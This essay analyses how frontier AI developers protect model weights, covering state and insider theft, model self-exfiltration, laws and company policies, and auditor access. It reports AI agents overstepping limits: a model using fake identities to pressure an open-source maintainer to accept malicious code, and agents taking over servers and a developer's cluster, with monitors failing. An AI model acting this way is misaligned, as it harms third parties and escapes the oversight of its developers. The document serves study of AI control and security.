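The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar problem in late July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no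 real-world harm. The report mentions no copying of weights and says that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems.

AISI discovered the incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test machine. It contained the problem within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Monitoring outgoing traffic is a standard defence against theft, and here it detected model behaviour that did not involve stealing weights.

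### The August rating and an objection to it

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in a new risk report on 14 August. The August commentary attributes the change mainly to the AISI case, but says Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The company still expected to catch a self-exfiltration or a persistent rogue deployment and limit the damage.

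Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop a future self-exfiltration. Mowshowitz also rejects the argument that the harm would be limited, and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model at the time, would be anything other than quite bad. Another objection is that Anthropic defines rogue deployment so strictly that anything meeting the definition would probably attract attention. Smaller or briefer versions are presumably less well covered. Anthropic had also failed to notice its own models hacking real companies until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check.

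The objection about limited harm seems at least half right. During the July incident, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, so an escaped model might struggle to pay for servers. But OpenAI's agents used dozens of Hugging Face's servers without paying. Machines that can run a frontier model are harder to find and to use unnoticed than ordinary web servers, though a good hacker could probably do both.

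A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be dangerous even if it then did nothing. As Anthropic acknowledged in April, that server might have weaker security, and criminals or spies could steal the weights from it. Self-exfiltration can therefore lead to misuse by whoever steals the weights.

The point about noticing is stronger still, because Anthropic's confidence depends on its monitors, and monitors performed poorly over the summer. OpenAI's were not running during the tests that mattered, and one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have accepted the model's excuse.

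### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused some training. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also isolating its test machines better and tightening access to weights. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI suspended internal uses of its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security standards. Meta ran its own search and found that its models had broken out too.

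AISI is adding monitors that can block an action during a test, as well as finer controls on internet access. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added a similar real-time monitor, which ends the task if a model tries to escape. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "our own models hacking out" as a risk alongside weight theft. It describes a security effort that began in April, before the company knew of the incidents. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Blocking traffic and removing accounts would hinder a model as well as a spy.

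### How much of the double benefit survives

Theft defences probably do make self-exfiltration harder. Moving a terabyte is as slow for a model as for a spy, and a model has fewer ways around the transfer limit. The summer's incidents did not test this, because nobody reported a model trying to take its own weights. The conclusion is based on reasoning about how the defences work and on Anthropic's own grade of "weak".

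Weight security does little against a rogue internal deployment. As far as OpenAI's account goes, the weights stayed in place while its agents did their damage. An egress limit meant to stop a terabyte from leaving would hardly slow an agent whose commands take up a few kilobytes. Blocking all outside connections would have helped more, but not against the agents that took over OpenAI's own cluster.

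Keeping the weights in-house still mattered in July, because OpenAI could quarantine the model once it understood what was happening. But 68 days passed between the agents' first message and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Weight security kept OpenAI able to intervene throughout that period, but did not help it detect that it needed to.

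## How well are the leading developers' weights protected now?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep ordinary criminals away from their weights, but neither can count on keeping out a capable state. The evidence for this is limited, and much of it comes from a newspaper story with unnamed sources and from Anthropic's descriptions of its own defences.

### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal's summary of the story, two people familiar with the matter put the companies at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer should be able to stop criminal syndicates and industrial spies. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

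Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has since examined how well the two companies protect themselves, was slightly harsher, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The difference may be small, because RAND's levels are lists of minimum measures and a company that lacks one of them falls short of the level. The risk depends on which measure is missing. A company that failed only to monitor its air conditioners would be much safer than one that let employees copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

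The rating also applies to each company as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out. A company may protect its newest model better than its older ones, or less well if researchers are still working on it every day.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, since an outsider can't easily find out how many copies of a model exist or how many employees can read one. But an assessor who can't see inside will miss weaknesses as well as strengths, so the lack of access is a reason to trust the rating less, not to think that the true level is higher.

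Rosen wants the companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified assessments of the threat, which private companies can't produce.

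Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies spend too little on security given their warnings about AI, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Outsiders can't easily judge how much would be enough. Anthropic has moved staff to security this year, but staff numbers are a poor measure of whether a spy could get in.

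### What Anthropic claimed in February and August

Anthropic's risk reports support the newspaper's main point. They are better evidence than unnamed sources, because the company has little to gain from admitting that states could steal its models. The table compares Anthropic's February report with the August one, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises it.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
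|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company aims to stop | Most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| Attackers it does not claim to stop | Sophisticated insiders, and states with new attack methods | The same |
| Main controls | Ten | The same ten |
| Details withheld from the public | Some text on approval by a second person | Caveats on six of the ten controls |
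| The gap | Stopping the excluded attackers would take more investment than Anthropic had achieved | No frontier developer can stop them, Anthropic included |

In February Anthropic also excluded, from the attackers it expects to stop, about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else has found. It was less clear about whether its protections cover untargeted attacks by states. One passage excludes only state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, which implies that the company expects to stop other state attacks. Another describes the protections as covering non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, and does not mention untargeted state attacks.

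Several of the ten controls are meant to make a stolen login useless. The system requires a physical key and a second person's approval, and it rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Cloud accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour. Another control stops anyone from writing the weights to outside cloud storage.

A criminal would find it very difficult to get past these protections. A state might avoid most of that difficulty by recruiting an engineer or attacking the software that enforces the rules, which is presumably why Anthropic doesn't promise protection against states.

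The two reports list the same controls, although Anthropic was doing other work at the time, such as blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters. The caveats changed, however. According to the commentary, Anthropic withheld qualifications to six controls in August without saying which six. It may have found new weaknesses or described old ones more honestly. Keeping the qualifications from attackers makes sense, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the exceptions are minor or serious.

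Anthropic expects protection to get harder, and gave three reasons in August. It keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies. Attackers are getting better AI faster than defenders are improving their defences. And as the company checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If that is right, a developer that spends only on the safeguards around a model may push attackers towards stealing the model itself.

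### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs many of its models on other companies' computers. In February it offered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which require its stronger protections, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had also put versions of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds for users with security clearances, and did not monitor their use of it. So people outside Anthropic operate machines that hold its weights, and some of those people work for Google, which sells a rival model.

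Since 2025 Anthropic has faced a public dispute over whether it promised to protect its weights from such people. Its security standard covered corporate espionage and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have that access or can request it.

One critic argued online that an executive at a cloud company is not an insider at Anthropic in any normal sense, because Anthropic's policy treats data-centre companies as suppliers. On this view, an executive who used that position to copy Claude's weights would be committing corporate espionage, which Anthropic had promised to guard against. The critic doubted that Anthropic could stop this and concluded, with some reservations, that the company was violating its own policy.

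Anthropic's side replied that the threat was out of scope and that a policy update on 14 May 2025 had made this clear. On this reading, a person's access to the machines matters regardless of who employs them. Another reply to the critic was that people may have permission to use something without being able to take it away. The critic answered that an attacker would be unlikely to stay within their permissions.

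Anthropic's reading avoids a violation, but only by making the exemption much larger. The critic reckoned that it would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when the critic and others had understood it to cover 50 to 100. The number matters because a spy needs only one of them. If each of N people has a chance q of being willing to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

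1 − (1 − q)^N

If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, an invented figure, the chance that at least one is willing is about 7% for 75 people and 92% for 2,500. A willing thief would still have to get a terabyte past the transfer limits, and many people with some kind of access could never read out the whole file.

The policy's wording allows either reading. Anthropic defines insiders by their access, which supports the company's reading, but "insider" usually means one's own staff, and few readers would have guessed that the exemption might cover thousands of people. The critic had some sympathy for how hard such a policy is to get right. In its February report, Anthropic kept the access-based definition without clarifying whose employees it covers. It also dropped its fixed lists of required controls as too rigid, which will make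 it harder for either side to prove its case by checking a list.

If confidential computing hardware were good enough to hide the weights from whoever operates the machine, it would matter far less who the operators were, and much of the dispute would be unnecessary.

### Break-ins, but no confirmed theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there were no known confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed since. However, attackers and friendly testers have breached the leading developers' security in other ways.

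In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach the weights. Without the weights, they could not keep using the models after Anthropic cut off their access.

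In a related failure from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors who rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Only their employers had vetted them. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of what they would have caught, so the gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges. During that time, someone who wanted help with a pathogen would have had a better chance of getting it by applying for a job rating answers than by trying to steal the weights. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse.

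OpenAI's systems were also easier to enter than one might expect. In September 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke in with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The break-in doesn't show that they could have reached OpenAI's model weights, because getting into a company's systems is only the first step towards them. But three people at a small firm have far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

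States have been attacking harder targets. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the hackers used Artex, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks and lets its operators target many organisations. If the suspicion is correct, the kind of attacker that Anthropic does not claim to stop can get into networks whose owners have spent decades preparing for such attacks.

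A state may also have people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claims to be 90% sure that Chinese spies work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is a former insider's personal estimate, and it doesn't identify any spy. A spy at a company of thousands might not have access to the weights.

There is weak evidence that Chinese AI companies don't have Claude's weights. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A company with its own copy of Claude would not need those accounts. But Chinese intelligence could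 have a copy and keep it from Chinese companies, since sharing it would risk revealing the theft.

The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Copying leaves the original in place, and a state would try to keep the copy secret. If p is the chance that somebody stole a model during the year, and d is the chance that the company would have noticed, then the chance of a theft, given that the company noticed nothing, is

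p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 10%, again an invented figure. If the company would notice nine thefts in ten, a year with no detected theft lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would notice only one in five, the chance barely changes, falling to about 8%. Criminals are probably closer to the first case, because they are less careful and might try to sell what they took, while the most capable states are probably closer to the second.

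### Developers outside the two ratings

The newspaper's account concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither rating can be applied to Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's AI division. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers, which would include all of these companies. But Anthropic has no inside knowledge of its competitors' defences, and a company with a weakness has some reason to say that everyone shares it. The claim is still plausible, because some of the hardware required for a full defence does not exist yet.

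Google runs its models in its own data centres, so it has less reason to worry about a cloud partner's staff. It still has to worry about its own employees, as the theft of its chip-design documents showed. Meta's LLaMA model leaked after the company chose to share it with outside researchers, so the leak is poor evidence of how Meta guards a model it wants to keep to itself.

When Chinese developers publish a model's weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, nobody needs to steal them and the developer no longer controls them. But these developers also have models they have not yet released, and others they keep back for commercial reasons. American intelligence agencies would presumably like to see some of those, so Chinese companies face the same kind of attacker that worries Rosen.

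### Hardening by July and training in January

Anthropic has set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to completing a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, most of them small. A majority is an odd target because, as the company itself writes, security depends on the weakest link, and an attacker will look for the improvements that haven't been made. But if Anthropic had promised to complete every improvement, it might have listed fewer of them.

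In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own. Having its own data centres should eventually make it less dependent on cloud companies' staff, but it will have to provide the guards and locked racks itself.

Isolation from the internet, which Rosen recommends, is further off. In May Anthropic postponed a project on isolated networks to concentrate on the general hardening. It doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built a prototype and run real workloads in it to find out how much productivity researchers would lose, but it had put off the physical controls such a site would need. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, so it may have become more optimistic, at least about running models rather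 than developing them.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from a particular set of weights. This resembles the proposal for catching weights hidden in ordinary answers, though Anthropic says it aims to check that nobody has tampered with the model's output. As part of the work, it began signing all of its internal traffic between models and the programs that use them. The signing has caught one harmless fault so far.

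Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, but it is far from that goal. In August there were still simple ways to switch off its monitoring of internal AI use. Early in the year, a researcher from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

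On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research, EconoTimes reports.

The delay gives Anthropic more time to improve its defences before it has a more valuable model to protect. The 14-day wait could also help if staff use it to check the model before giving it access to the company's systems, but it doesn't protect the finished weights from theft.

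Anthropic thinks its models might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its deadline for hardening its systems is July. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so a run that starts in January could produce the company's most valuable weights well before the hardening is finished.

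## What do laws and company policies require, and for which of the two reasons?

European and Californian rules on model weights are meant to prevent both the misuse of stolen models and models escaping their developer's control. American export rules and the companies' own policies tie weight security mostly to misuse. The European code lists specific security measures, while California requires companies to publish their own and follow them. Anthropic has turned some of its strictest requirements into recommendations.

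### A European code that treats the model as a possible insider

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to secure those models and keep their risks acceptable. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

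Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission says will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies another way.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such outside groups are roughly what SL3 should stop. The signatory must also include any other attackers it should expect given what its models can do, but the chapter doesn't specify whether this last group includes states.

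Signatories must keep a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, check the backgrounds of people who might get access, and limit how fast data can leave through software that accesses the weights. They should use confidential computing "as appropriate". A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose.

The chapter requires security for both reasons. Every signatory must assess risks including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the definition of "insider threats" covers AI models as well as people. Companies therefore have to run models in sandboxes to make self-exfiltration harder. If a model or a thief gets access to the weights in secure storage, the company must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

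However, the security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The release of Kimi K3 may have exempted a number of weaker closed models. This exemption makes sense for preventing misuse, because a thief could download something better, but it makes less sense for keeping the developer's control, because the availability of a better model doesn't make a stolen copy of a flawed one easier to correct. Samwald and colleagues also don't explain how to compare two models when one is worse at office work but better at designing pathogens.

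For models that are not exempt, the commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it also covers retired models whose weights the company keeps.

### State laws that make companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

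The law sets no minimum level of protection and leaves much for companies to decide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies covered by the European and Californian rules, suggests reaching the SL3 security level before developing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. It notes that the European code requires neither that threshold nor that level of protection. In California, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, though it must publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

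SB 53 is also based on both reasons, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control. But a developer has to report the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. It must do so within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly, the company might never have to tell California.

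In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would close this gap by treating the unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident in itself. The law would keep a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to that. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft or escape of weights whenever it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law largely into line with California's, including its two reasons, but set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Illinois passed another transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026.

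### The export rule that never took effect

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted the export of model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Published weights were exempt. The department's reason was to prevent misuse, since adversaries might use advanced models to develop weapons or attack computer networks, for example.

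Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. That left no general export control written specifically for weights. The department can still act against particular models, as it did in its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that order did not require Anthropic to protect the weights better.

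Export controls are a weak defence against theft because a thief would ignore the licence requirement. But they can limit how many copies of the weights a company places in foreign data centres, which leaves fewer places to steal them from.

### How Anthropic's requirements became recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) linked dangerous abilities to protections the company had to have in place. Most of these protections belonged to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and untargeted attacks by states.

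The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reason concerns only misuse. Anthropic could not correct a stolen copy even if the copy added nothing to a state's weapons programme.

If the company could not meet the standard, even with temporary measures, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

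Anthropic explained what the security was for in the policy's change log. For weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. For models able to automate junior research work, it worried about sabotage inside the company, which generally did not depend on stolen weights. It still required ASL-3 security for those models too, along with a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals.

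Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February. It separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this separation. The thresholds have changed, so the rows below match only roughly.

| What the model can do | Required in May 2025 | Company plan in July 2026 | Recommendation to the industry in July 2026 |
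|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of weapons | ASL-3 security | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 security, expected but not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security at roughly SL4 |
| Automate junior research (2025) or sabotage work from a trusted position (2026) | ASL-3 security and a written case on misaligned goals | Report on the models' behaviour, monitoring and risk | Monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the model won't sabotage |
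| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Ambitious security research and logs of all critical development | Security at roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The last row changed most. In 2025 Anthropic required itself to protect against theft by states before it trained or deployed such a model. Now it recommends that protection to everyone but says it cannot commit to it alone. Its own plan includes "moonshot" security research projects, which are a much weaker commitment than the 2025 requirement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company started two of them in April.

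In the third row, on misaligned models, the 2026 policy does not mention theft. Anthropic seems to have concluded that weight security does little against sabotage from within, which fits the summer's incidents.

Anthropic's duty to pause has also become conditional. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it does not. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and lack strong protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

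According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws won't necessarily weaken along with the RSP, since Anthropic handles California's SB 53 in a separate document.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair point about what the old text allowed, but having to abandon a public requirement embarrasses a company much more than missing a goal that it never called a commitment.

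### What triggers protection at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or improving AI. The first two categories concern misuse. The third also concerns loss of control, because OpenAI worries that research could speed up until people can no longer oversee the models. At the next level, "Critical", the company should stop development until it has defined adequate protections.

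The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends at least SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The higher levels for AI research models are reasonable if a thief could use those models to develop weapons or cyberattack abilities. For models that might deceive their developers, the framework relies on monitoring their reasoning rather than on securing their weights.

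### Paying for security that rivals skip

Anthropic attributes the change in its policy to a collective action problem. If one company pauses development to build better protections while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses influence over how the technology develops. The same argument applies to the cost of weight security.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two companies have equally dangerous models, and that thieves have chances p₁ and p₂ of stealing them. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is

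1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If two companies each have a 50% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one is robbed is 75%. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own chance to 5%, the combined chance falls by 22.5 percentage points, to 52.5%. If the second company then spends the same amount and also gets to 5%, the combined chance falls by nearly 43 points more, to about 10%. A company's security is therefore worth more to the public when other companies are secure too, but no company can count on the others.

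The other two companies' policies also allow for this. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Google DeepMind notes that its measures have their full value only if other developers take similar ones.

The argument is much weaker for developer control than for misuse, because a company that guards its weights well can still correct its own model even if every competitor's weights have been stolen.

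If Anthropic is right about its 2025 controls, some security measures slow a company down only a little. The competitive pressure is strongest at SL4 and SL5, where the measures would take a developer a lot of time.

### The case for and against binding rules

A law could solve the problem by making competitors pay for security too. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a certain size for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block any that failed. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for their weights, test their defences regularly, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

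Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, and says this is why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. Security rules can also go out of date quickly, and a legislature would take much longer than a company to replace a list of required controls. The European code partly avoids this by stating the purpose of each measure and letting companies choose another way to achieve it.

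A harder objection is that, according to Anthropic, nobody can yet meet the strictest standard. A law that required it now would either halt frontier development or go unenforced. Requiring developers to reach SL3 immediately and SL4 by a fixed date seems more workable, and would give suppliers a reason to build the missing hardware.

American law also could not make Chinese developers guard their weights, so it would do little to prevent misuse of abilities that Chinese open models already have. It would still help American companies keep control of their own models.

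Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a legal minimum, because it has already spent heavily on security and the minimum would probably cost its less careful competitors more. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposal closely, but it does not weaken the collective action argument, which doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Rules that also let evaluators in

The European code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models and to give those evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, its hidden reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any.

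The drafters saw that this could conflict with security, so evaluators need their own security procedures, background checks still apply to anyone who might reach the weights, and the company must add protections suited to the extra access. But the company decides what access is appropriate, so it could cite security to refuse an awkward request. It must tell the AI Office what access it gave, which at least lets the regulator notice if it always gives very little.

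SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law gives assessors no right to examine a model. Anthropic's legislative proposal, summarized in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. It leaves governments and the industry to ensure that evaluators get enough access to the models.

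Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to examine its risk report if the report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report, but the policy doesn't promise them access to the model. Security has also reduced scrutiny inside the company. Until July, Anthropic had to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but now it must show it to at least 200 employees.

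None of these rules gives a right of access to an alignment researcher whom neither the company nor a regulator has chosen.

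## What do outside alignment researchers lose when they cannot reach the weights?

Without a special arrangement, a researcher can study a closed model only as a customer does, by sending it questions and reading the answers. Outsiders have found many faults this way, including GPT-4o's flattery. But answers alone are weak evidence of why a model behaves well, which alignment researchers also want to know because a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons may stop when it gets the chance to do damage.

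### From reading answers to holding the weights

Each degree of access makes different questions easier to answer.

| What the researcher has | What it allows | An alignment question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Asking questions and staging test scenarios | Does the model deceive people in situations the researcher can think of? |
| Outputs with probabilities | Seeing how likely each alternative token was | How likely is a harmful answer that almost never appears? |
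| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on chosen examples | Is the model hiding an ability? |
| Internal activity | Recording the numbers that pass between the model's layers | Does the model's activity look different when it lies? |
| Full weights | Changing the internal activity, searching systematically for inputs that cause failures, keeping a copy | Does the model behave well only because it suspects a test? |
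| Training data and process | Seeing what the model learned from and what earned it rewards | Did the training teach the bad behaviour? |

The last row is separate from the others because a company can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data secret, or show an auditor the data without the weights.

Researchers can study rare behaviour with much less work if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request one time in 10,000. A researcher who sees only the answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes", while one who sees the probabilities could find the rate from a single reply.

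It is much harder to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but that Apollo worried the model had recognised them as tests. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with the model before its release.

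With the weights, a researcher could record the model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then calculate

test signal = average activity on tests − average activity in ordinary use

The researcher would rerun the test while subtracting this signal from the model's activity. If a previously honest model starts to deceive, its honesty probably depended on recognising the test. The result needs careful checking, because interfering with a model's activity can also create new faults.

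Specialists call access to outputs alone "black-box", full access "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box", but they define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with training data and company documents. A company that reports giving an auditor "grey-box access" should therefore also list what the auditor could do.

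In practice, most outsiders have the access described in the first row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

### The argument that outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can audit a model rigorously from its outputs alone. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

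An auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so black-box tests are unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular sequence of three tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all.

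An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, to estimate which small changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to misbehaving. These estimates help guide the search for a prompt that triggers the misbehavior, though the search may still miss it.

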